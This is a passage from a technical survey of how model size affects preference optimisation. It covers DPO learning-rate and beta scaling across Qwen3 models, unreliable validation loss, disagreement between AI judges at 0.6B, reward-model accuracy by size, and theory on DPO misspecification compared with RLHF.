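They suggest that capacity is the reason. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the answer, and a pointwise loss makes the model use capacity to remove that bias, even though the bias doesn't affect which answer wins. To test this, they trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units on artificial preferences, using a thousand random seeds per setting. With one unit, the accuracies of pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped. With three, pairwise losses did better, and with more than four, the task became easy and the two groups converged again. When they removed the bias from the data, both groups did equally well at every size.

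A network with three hidden units is far from a language model, so this is more an illustration than a proof. It suggests that size plays a different role from the one Li proposes. The choice among preference losses makes little difference when a model is too weak for a task or when the task is easy for it. One kind of loss has an advantage only between those extremes.

### Effects on other tests

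The gains Li measured on GSM8K did not carry over to harder mathematics. The five trained 1.5B models scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on the 5,000 problems in MATH, although their GSM8K scores were spread over 19 points. The standard error of each MATH score is about 0.6 points, more than the gap between first and last, so the order is probably due to chance. That includes SimPO's move from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, which Li points out. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO raised the 7B model's score on 500 MATH problems from 36.7% to 50.1%, so preference optimisation can improve scores on competition mathematics when the model is larger and the training data is broader.

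General abilities hardly moved either. Li averaged three tests of science questions and commonsense reasoning, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

| Model | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT | 59.1 | 68.8 |
| DPO | 59.2 | 68.7 |
| IPO | 59.3 | 69.1 |
| KTO | 59.4 | 68.7 |
| SimPO | 59.0 | 68.4 |
| SGRPO | 59.5 | – |

Anthropic's small models lost much of their general ability during RLHF in 2022, but nothing similar happened here at 1.5B. SimPO had the lowest average at both sizes, as one might expect of a method with no reference model, but it lost only 0.3 and 0.6 points. The losses may have been small because the starting models were stronger and because the training was short, used a low learning rate and covered only school mathematics.

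Training on people's preferences in conversation can have a different effect. When Meng and colleagues trained 7B and 8B models on general chat data, almost every preference method lowered GSM8K scores in at least one setting. ORPO was the exception, and they think its built-in SFT term protected it. Li's training pairs, by contrast, came from the same kind of problem as the test, and the answers were either right or wrong. Li's results are therefore most useful to someone who wants to improve a small model on a task that a program can mark.

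## How DPO settings change with model size

Several of the experiments so far trained models of every size with the same learning rate and beta. If the best settings change with size, shared settings suit some models better than others, and a badly tuned model can look like one that lacks capacity. Mahadik and colleagues measured how much the best settings change with size by training Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters under many combinations of learning rate and beta. They added three Llama models as a check.

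### The grid, the tests and the regret measure

The learning rate controls the size of each weight update. Mahadik and colleagues trained every model with the same nine DPO settings, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added settings where the best results seemed to lie outside these nine, for a total of 10 each for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and 18, 15 and 17 for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. The completed DPO runs and their evaluation took 11,849 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 processors.

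The results come from eleven tests. Four are chat tests: the Elo contests, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Two AI judges, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, independently marked the same chat answers, and the main results use Qwen's judgements. The other seven are fixed tests of science (ARC-Challenge and GPQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), commonsense (HellaSwag and PIQA), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and instruction following (IFEval).

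These tests use different scales, so each setting's score on a test became a number of standard deviations above or below the average for that model size. The mean of these numbers over a group of tests is the setting's combined score, $Z$. Regret then expresses how much a developer loses by choosing one setting instead of the best:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{Z_{\text{best}} - Z_{\text{chosen}}}{Z_{\text{best}} - Z_{\text{worst}}}.$$

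The best setting has a regret of zero and the worst has a regret of one. Regret doesn't measure how much the settings differ in quality, so the worst of ten nearly equal settings still has a regret of one.

At 4B, the best and worst DPO settings differed by 295 Elo points, more than DPO's 176-point gain over the SFT checkpoint. If the best setting produced that gain, the worst scored about 119 points below the checkpoint and would lose two thirds of its head-to-head comparisons with it. A developer who had tried only the worst setting would have concluded that DPO harms a 4B model.

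The paper reports the gain over SFT only at 4B, so it shows how the best settings change with size, but not whether DPO helps a well-tuned small model more or less than a well-tuned large one.

### Preferred learning rates

The table gives the learning rate of the best setting at each size, in millionths.

| Qwen3 model | All eleven tests | Chat tests | Fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 | 8 (highest tested) | 4 |
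| 1.7B | 8 (highest tested) | 4 | 8 (highest tested) |
| 4B | 2 | 0.4 (lowest tested) | 2 |
| 8B | 1 | 0.4 (lowest tested) | 4 (highest tested) |
| 14B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 (highest tested) |

Across all eleven tests, the best learning rate doubles between 0.6B and 1.7B, then falls to a twentieth of its peak by 14B. The evidence for the fall is stronger than for the rise. On the chat tests, the best single setting has a lower learning rate at 1.7B than at 0.6B, although a smooth surface fitted to all the settings puts the best rate higher at 1.7B. The highest rate was also run only once at each of these two sizes. On the fixed tests, the best rate does not decline steadily with model size, and it is the same at 14B as at 0.6B.

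Many of the best values are at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may lie outside it. The same is true of beta, for which the best value over all eleven tests was 0.01 at every model size, the lowest value in the grid.

Mahadik and colleagues don't establish why larger models do better with smaller updates, but SFT shows a similar pattern. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that larger models have lower best learning rates and are the first to become unstable when the rate is too high. The Llama results partly agree. On chat tests, the best rate fell from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 1B to 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 3B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 8B, but over all eleven tests it rose from 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 1B to 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 3B and 8B. The 8B model also comes from an earlier Llama release than the other two.

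### Reusing a small model's settings

Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a larger one would save a lot of computation. Of the nine shared settings, a learning rate of 4e-6 with a beta of 0.01 was the best for the 1.7B model over all eleven tests. At 4B, the same setting had a regret of 0.997, nearly as bad as the worst of the nine.

The same setting was also the best of the nine at 0.6B, and at 8B its regret was only 0.287. The harm therefore doesn't grow steadily with the difference in size. Each setting was trained only once, so an unlucky run could explain some of the extreme result at 4B.

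On the chat tests, the rankings of the nine settings agree between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, with a correlation of 0.70, and among the three larger models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between a small model and a large one is negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. Bad luck in one run can't explain this wider pattern. The likely reason is that the shared learning rates are at or below the best chat rates for the two small models but above those for the three large models. Raising the rate within that range tends to help the small models and hurt the large ones.

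Similar size doesn't guarantee similar settings either. The overall rankings correlated positively for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 1B (0.67), but negatively for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3B (−0.67) and for the two 8B models (−0.40).

Short trial runs on the target model were a better guide. After 600 of about 2,000 steps, the ranking of settings had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the final ranking at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, but only 0.63 at 14B. At 4B, the setting that ranked first after 600 steps also ranked first at the end. For very small models, evaluation can take more compute than training. The ten runs at 0.6B took 234 GPU-hours to train and 410 to evaluate, including intermediate checkpoints and both judges.

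### Why validation loss misleads

Choosing the run with the lowest DPO loss on held-out preference pairs would avoid most of this testing, but with 1,300 pairs this rule gave an average regret of 0.50 on the fixed tests and 0.62 on the chat tests. At 0.6B, the run with the lowest loss used the worst setting for chat.

One problem is that the loss depends only on beta multiplied by $\Delta$, the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. A gap of 100 with a beta of 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.313, as a gap of 50 with a beta of 0.02. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows how much the loss can conceal. The table compares two ways of training a 4B Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, each averaged over four seeds.

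| Measure | Beta 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | Beta 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The losses are almost identical, but one model has moved about three times as far from its reference and does much worse at chat. These runs used plain gradient descent, which needs far higher learning rates than the optimiser in the Qwen3 grid.

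Comparing only runs with the same beta removes this problem but does not make the loss reliable. In the Qwen3 grid, the correlation between a lower loss and a better overall score among such runs ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. The loss measures how a model rates answers that other models wrote, but most tests that matter for chat depend on the answers it writes itself.

Ranking accuracy on the training pairs tracked the overall score much more closely in the two smallest models than in the larger ones. Within each beta, the correlation was 0.95 at 0.6B and 1.00 at 1.7B, but only −0.40 to 0.11 in the larger models. Each beta had only a few learning rates to compare, so the exact figures mean little. The preference margin can be even more misleading. In experiments on a 7B Llama 2 model, *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and performance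 on logic, so choosing the run with the widest margin would have favoured the models that were worst at logic.

### How beta and the learning rate interact

Beta also affects how fast a model trains. The size of the DPO gradient with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

At the start of training the gap is zero, so this equals $\beta/2$. Halving beta therefore halves the first update under plain gradient descent, as halving the learning rate would. When Kruzhilov varied beta over a twentyfold range, the initial gradient stayed proportional to beta within about 2%.

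This complicates the usual rule that a smaller beta allows a larger departure from the reference model. Suppose that training effectively stops once the gradient falls to some small value $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ and solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the gradient is too weak from the start to move the model. Above that point, the gap grows until beta reaches about $4.6\tau$ and then shrinks. A 4B Qwen3 model followed this pattern under plain gradient descent. Its KL divergence per token was 0.04 at a beta of 0.0005, 1.00 at 0.0025, 0.54 at 0.01 and 0.01 at 0.3. A very small beta allows the model to move far from the reference model, but with a fixed learning rate it may never do so.

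The Qwen3 grid largely escapes this effect because Mahadik and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. With the factor of beta written separately, the change in a weight is

$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the rest of the gradient and of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Unless beta is also tiny, it cancels. In one of Kruzhilov's 4B runs, beta would have had to be about 0.00000065 at the start of training for $\epsilon$ to halve the update. The lowest beta in the Qwen3 grid was about 15,000 times larger.

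With AdamW, beta mainly changes how much influence each pair has relative to the others. Suppose the model has a gap of 50 on one pair and −20 on another, which it has pushed the wrong way. At a beta of 0.01, the gradient weights are 0.38 and 0.55, so the misranked pair has about 1.5 times as much influence. At 0.04, the weights are 0.12 and 0.69, and it has almost six times as much. With a low beta, training keeps pushing on pairs the model already ranks correctly, and the learning rate affects how far the model moves as a result. A developer who tunes beta or the learning rate while holding the other fixed can therefore miss the best combination.

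Model families also respond differently to beta. In the 7B experiments of *The Viscosity of Logic*, a Mistral model changed abruptly as beta varied, while a Qwen1.5 model changed smoothly. Training with a high beta also caused losses of ability that remained after beta was lowered, which could matter for methods that adapt beta during training.

### A change of preference data

The best settings depend on the data as well as the model. Mahadik and colleagues' main dataset was Dolci, from the Olmo 3 project. They repeated the nine shared settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with the same SFT checkpoints and tests. The table gives the best learning rate in millionths, followed by the best beta.

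| Qwen3 model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of the Dolci setting on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, of the nine settings, the best on each dataset was the worst on the other. The decline in the preferred learning rate with model size also doesn't appear on UltraFeedback, where every model did best at the highest rate in the shared grid. The best rate could be higher than that and might differ between sizes, but these runs can't show whether either is true.

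The length of training may explain part of the difference. A run on UltraFeedback had about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on Dolci. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives about 0.0019 for the 8B model's best UltraFeedback setting and 0.0020 for its best Dolci setting, so a higher rate may make up for a shorter run. This cannot explain the whole difference, because the same setting worked best for the 0.6B model on both datasets.

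The final learning rates in *Olmo 3* also suggest that model size is only one influence. For models that reason before answering, *Olmo 3* used almost the same rate at 7B (8 × 10⁻⁸) and 32B (7 × 10⁻⁸). For the 7B model that answers directly, it used 1 × 10⁻⁶, more than twelve times the rate for the 7B reasoning model. The datasets also differed, and *Olmo 3* used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer.

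### When the judges disagree at 0.6B

For models of 1.7B parameters and up, the two AI judges ranked the nine shared settings almost identically on the combined chat tests, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. At 0.6B, the correlation was −0.27. Two unrelated rankings of only nine settings would often produce a value like that, so the judges effectively didn't agree on which settings were better.

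The two judges' rankings differed most in the Elo contests, where their correlation was −0.73. The judges' top fives there shared only one setting, the smallest overlap possible with nine settings. On Arena-Hard, the correlation was 0.53.

Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the 0.6B model's answers may have been too similar for the judges to tell apart. The Elo contests also add noise, because both the models' answers and the judges' verdicts involve random sampling. But noise may not be the only cause, because the four chat tests agreed moderately under the Qwen judge, with an average correlation of 0.47, so that judge seems to have detected some real difference between the settings. The Gemma judge may have scored weak answers on different qualities.

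Either way, a single AI judge may not reliably measure a small gain from changing DPO settings at 0.6B, since another judge could reverse it. Both judges could still detect a large improvement over the SFT checkpoint, but the paper doesn't compare their verdicts on that. The disagreement also weakens the evidence that the best learning rate for chat rises between 0.6B and 1.7B, because the best rate at 0.6B depends on the Qwen judge.

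### Poor tuning or limited capacity

Using the same settings at every size can make either small or large models look incapable of learning from preferences. The comparison of eight training methods used a learning rate of 1e-6 for all its models. That was the best overall rate for Qwen3 8B on Dolci but only an eighth of the best rate at 1.7B, so a small model trained at that rate might learn much less than it could. A rate of 4e-6 with a beta of 0.01 would make larger models look incapable instead, since it was the best shared setting at 0.6B and 1.7B but nearly the worst at 4B.

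It is hard to correct an older experiment for this, because the direction of the error isn't obvious. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that their smaller models might have needed a lower learning rate, whereas the smaller Qwen3 models mostly worked best with a higher one. Rafailov and colleagues' one-billion-parameter Pythia model moved too far from its reference under settings that suited larger models, which also suggests that smaller models need gentler training. The model families, data and numbers of updates all differed between these experiments.

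Related kinds of training have the same problem. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to imitate a larger one. Within a tenfold range of learning rates, one method's accuracy varied by 49.5 points and the other's by 19.8, so the gap between them depended heavily on the rate they shared. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), many variants of LoRA reached about the same peak score once each had a suitable learning rate. Neither result concerns DPO, but both show why a difference under shared settings is weak evidence that the methods or models differ in what they can do.

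*Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) describes DPO as extremely sensitive to the learning rate and warns that poor tuning may have weakened the baselines in earlier studies. Hyperparameter searches are still often narrow. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies the learning rate and beta as the most sensitive settings but tries only two learning rates, one twice the other.

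*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) used a better method to compare sizes, tuning DPO separately for models with 135 million, 360 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The search first tried six learning rates spanning a factor of 500, then fixed the learning rate before tuning the other settings, so it could have missed good combinations of learning rate and beta.

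A fair comparison would also give every size the same number of attempts and train the best settings with several seeds. The best of 18 single runs will tend to look better than the best of 10 through luck, which would favour Qwen3 4B over the two smaller models. The choice of tests adds uncertainty too. When Mahadik and colleagues repeatedly resampled their eleven tests, the setting that originally scored best of the nine shared ones still came first in 48% to 71% of the samples, depending on model size.

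## Whether small models learn which answer is better

A small model that gains little from well-tuned DPO may be unable to distinguish the better answer from the worse one, or it may be able to distinguish them but unable to write the better one. A policy needs both abilities, but a reward model only scores answers, so testing reward models isolates the first.

Reward models with fewer than two billion parameters can judge answers well if their training data is clean. They fall furthest behind larger models when several answers are equally correct, and also lag on factual questions and on pairs where style is misleading. It is less clear how much of this ability DPO gives a small policy.

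### Reward models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Annotators first checked a small set by hand. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the checked ones as examples, and reward models helped filter the rest. The team trained Qwen3 and Llama models on the filtered pairs with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives each model's average score on seven benchmarks and its scores on four narrower tests. The last row is the best earlier open reward model.

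| Reward model | Seven benchmarks | Misleading style | Factuality | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
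| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| Earlier 70B model | 73.8 | 54.0 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 86.2 |

The 1.7B model has a higher average score than the 70B model, but the 70B model is well ahead on factuality. It also has the highest score in the table on ties, which tests whether a reward model gives equally correct answers similar scores and ranks them all above the wrong ones.

Within the Qwen3 series, size mattered more when the worse answer had the more impressive style. When the better answer had the more impressive style, the 0.6B model picked it 90.3% of the time and the 8B model 91.9%. When the worse answer did, the gap between the two models grew to 15 points. The base model also matters. At 8 billion parameters, Llama beat Qwen3 by 6.5 points on the same data, more than Qwen3 gained from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

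Much of the improvement over earlier reward models came from higher-quality data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the first reward model, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the earlier 70B one. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points, while those who also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidelines raised it by 3.2.

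Noisy labels may explain why Anthropic's preference models improved so slowly with size. Anthropic's formula predicts a gain of less than two points between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, while the Qwen3 models gained 8.4 points over the same range. The comparison is rough because the tests were different.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined which kinds of judgement improve with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on other datasets during training.

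Some of these datasets contain answers that read well but include an error or miss the point, and on those the loss fell steadily at every model size. Six others pair a correct answer with a wrong one, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The 1.5B model improved on none of them, the 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all six. On datasets that record what people or GPT-4 preferred, more training did not help at any size. This is partly because the models came to rely less on length and formatting, while some of the judges still favoured long, heavily formatted answers.

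The 1.5B model's failure on right-or-wrong questions may not reflect a limit on what a small model can judge. All three sizes used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the 1.5B model. The loss can also rise because a model has become overconfident, even if it ranks as many pairs correctly as before. Liu and colleagues' 0.6B model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, on a benchmark built largely from the same question sets. The 1.5B model's failure may instead come from the difficulty of learning correctness from forum votes.

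Wang and colleagues also trained 7B and 72B models on about 800,000 ordinary preference pairs, without the forum data. The table shows the models' ranking accuracy, adjusted for style.

| Test | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbots | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| Helpfulness, labelled by GPT-4 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 62.5 |
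| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 79.0 | 79.4 |

Making the reward model ten times larger helps a great deal when judging answers requires knowledge of the subject, but very little when the task is to predict which answer people like. This pattern has exceptions, since the two mathematics tests gave conflicting results. A small reward model may work nearly as well for a developer who wants a more pleasant chat model, while a developer who wants factual accuracy has more reason to use a large one.

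### Ranking accuracy in the policy

A policy has no separate score for an answer, but its ranking of two answers can be measured in two ways. Comparing their probabilities shows which one the policy is more likely to write. Comparing their log-ratios, as the DPO loss does, shows which one has become relatively more likely since training began. These rankings can differ. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the chosen one and DPO cuts this to 10 times, the chosen answer's log-ratio is now higher by 2.3, but the policy is still ten times as likely to write the rejected answer.

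*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that, even after preference training, well-known 7B models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, four such models scored between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These scores are affected by length, because preferred answers tend to be longer and a longer answer has a lower total probability. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the scores to 53% or 54%.

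They compared these scores with what perfect training would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen answer, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With 60% agreement and a beta of 0.1, the factor on the right is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The best policy therefore ranks the pair correctly unless the reference model gives the rejected answer more than about 58 times the probability of the preferred one. Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO, reached an accuracy of 42%, whereas perfect training would typically have given about 99%.

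The researchers then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO to see where the difference came from. In the Pythia model, validation loss was lowest when training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The main results held for all three models, so there is no evidence here that the problem is specific to small models.

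The loss formula explains why correction is slow. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on it has fallen to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

At a beta of 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.31 when $c$ is 10, and to 0.007 when $c$ is 50. If both answers are 200 tokens long, a $c$ of 50 is a difference of only 0.25 per token. A stronger reference model starts with fewer such errors, which should favour larger models.

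In a more recent paper, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) trained three smaller models with DPO and measured their ranking accuracy by probability. In one set of runs they trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest. In another they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the other two datasets. The table gives the percentage change from each model's starting accuracy.

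| Model | Same dataset, MMLU-Pro | Same dataset, RewardBench 2 | From UltraFeedback to MMLU-Pro | From UltraFeedback to RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +53 | +55 | +11 | −8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +40 | +77 | +6 | +14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +57 | +56 | +8 | +14 |

When trained on pairs like those in the test, the two small models improved at ranking answers by roughly as much as the 8B model. This is evidence against the idea that small models can't learn preferences at all. When trained on a different dataset, the 0.6B model gained more accuracy than the others on MMLU-Pro but lost accuracy on RewardBench 2, where both Llama models improved. These changes are relative to each model's starting accuracy, so a model that started lower needed fewer extra correct pairs to show the same percentage gain.

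### Better rankings and better answers

A model that ranks answers well may still write bad ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tracked ranking accuracy and win rate in a Pythia 2.8B model during DPO, using GPT-4 to judge the model's answers to 500 prompts. Both rose early in training. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the validation loss was still improving.

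The likely reason is that the preference pairs cover only a tiny part of what a model can write, and training hard on them can damage the general writing ability that came from pretraining. But in Mahadik and colleagues' two smallest Qwen3 models, overall scores closely followed ranking accuracy on the training pairs. Those models may not have changed enough for the two to diverge.

On questions with definite answers, a model can get better at ranking answers and at writing them at the same time. When Gopalan and colleagues trained the 8B Llama model on MMLU-Pro pairs, the share of questions it answered correctly in its own words rose from 25.4% to 46.6%. Training on UltraFeedback raised it only to 27.1%. The researchers published this comparison only for the 8B model, so it doesn't show whether a 1B model's answers would improve as readily along with its rankings.

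### One parameter and two kinds of prompt

A simple example shows how limited capacity can make DPO learn the wrong ranking. Suppose a developer has three preference pairs from casual questions for every pair from technical questions. The short answer is better on casual questions and the long answer on technical ones. The policy starts with equal odds of giving a short or long answer, and its single adjustable parameter changes those odds by the same amount on every prompt.

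Let $m$ be the scaled margin in favour of short answers. The average DPO loss is

$$L(m) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{4}\log \sigma(-m).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(m) = 3/4$, so $m = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. The overall loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.56, even though the loss on technical pairs has doubled to 1.39 and the policy now ranks every one of them wrongly.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the result depends only on the three-to-one ratio. Changing beta would not help either. At a beta of 0.1, a scaled margin of 1.1 means a log-ratio gap of 11, so the policy favours the short answer by about 59,000 to 1 on both technical and casual questions. Tripling the weight on technical pairs would bring $m$ back to zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

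A second parameter removes the conflict. With one parameter for casual questions and another for technical ones, each margin can grow in the right direction and the loss can approach zero. This works only if the model represents the difference between the two kinds of question, so a network with many weights could still face the same conflict over a distinction it has not learned.

A similar conflict appears in real training. In most of Wang and colleagues' Stack Exchange pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one. Very early in training, their models ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer was better, but only 57% when the shorter one was. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly, without falling on the first. The larger models also relied less on length, as did Rafailov and colleagues' larger Pythia models. Unlike the one-parameter policy, Wang and colleagues' models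 had enough capacity to resolve the conflict eventually, but a short training run may end before a small model does so.

### DPO as a misspecified estimator

The example is a case of misspecification, a statistician's term for fitting a model that cannot represent the truth. Gopalan and colleagues give a general account of it. Every setting of a policy's weights implies a reward for each answer, namely its scaled log-ratio. A policy with limited capacity can express only some patterns of reward. If the true rewards are among them, DPO trained on unlimited data finds them. Otherwise it finds the pattern that minimises

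$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p_{ij}\big),$$

where $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability the policy implies, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. The result depends on $n_{ij}$, so two developers with the same policy and equally accurate labels can end up with opposite rankings if they happened to compare different answers.

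Their example has one prompt and three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers that of the second, which is the best. If nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises $\theta$, which settles near 1 when beta is 1. The best answer's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. Neither noise nor poor coverage causes this drop, because the labels are all correct and the policy starts with equal probabilities. If most of the pairs had compared the first answer with the second, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and made the best answer more likely.

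To repair this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the score of each training answer. The scaled margin becomes

$$\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \delta_w - \delta_l.$$

AuxDPO's extra numbers account for the part of the preferences that the policy cannot express, while a penalty keeps them from changing the solution that RLHF would reach. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all three models. After training on UltraFeedback, the 0.6B model's result on RewardBench 2 fell by 8% with DPO but rose by 18% with AuxDPO.

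If misspecification is worse in small models, AuxDPO should help them most. In three of the four comparisons, its advantage over DPO was larger at 0.6B and 1B than at 8B. Some of the differences were tiny, and the models came from different families, so the evidence is weak.

It is also uncertain how much misspecification matters in practice. A 0.6B model has about 10,000 parameters for each pair in a dataset of 60,000 pairs, so in principle it can fit each one separately. The conflict is more likely to appear on new prompts, where the model has to apply whatever general rule it learned. The proofs also assume a large beta, but developers often use a small one.

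### When RLHF has the advantage

RLHF trains a reward model before it trains the policy, so the policy's limits need not distort what the reward model learns about preferences. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows when this helps, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
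|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best behaviour** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either may win |

A small policy with a good reward model belongs in the lower left cell. The two methods can give very different results, as a change to the earlier example shows. Suppose the short answer is worth one unit more than the long one on casual questions, but the long answer is worth five units more on technical questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer the better answer 73% of the time on casual questions and 99% on technical ones. With three casual pairs for every technical one, the policy's modelled preference for short answers at the DPO optimum equals the judges' average preference for them over all pairs, which is 55%, so DPO still pushes towards short answers.

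RLHF with an accurate reward model pushes the other way, because a five-unit difference in reward on a quarter of the prompts outweighs a one-unit difference on the other three quarters. If the worse answer to each prompt is worth nothing, the average reward before training is 1.0. At a beta of 0.1, DPO lowers it to 0.81 and RLHF raises it to 1.25. A preference can't be stronger than 100%, so DPO gives too little weight to the prompts where the choice of answer matters most.

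Shi and colleagues prove that collecting new pairs during training, as online DPO does, cannot always close this gap. When the policy and reward model have the same limits, however, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally, and online DPO can beat both. A developer who trains a 1B policy with a 1B reward model may therefore gain nothing from RLHF's extra reward-model stage, though a larger reward model could make that stage worthwhile.

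RLHF can also need less data than DPO, even when neither model lacks capacity. If the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, the error in a suitable reward model shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. In Shi and colleagues' construction, DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many pairs. The advantage depends on a training method that favours sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do explicitly.

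### A low loss with wrong rankings

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that minimising the DPO loss does not in general guarantee correct rankings, as measured by log-ratio. They consider two answers so similar that no available setting of the model can separate their scores by more than, say, 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then 0.688. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.693, yet their definition can count that tie as a wrong ranking. The loss can therefore be within 0.005 of its minimum while the ranking error is at its maximum.

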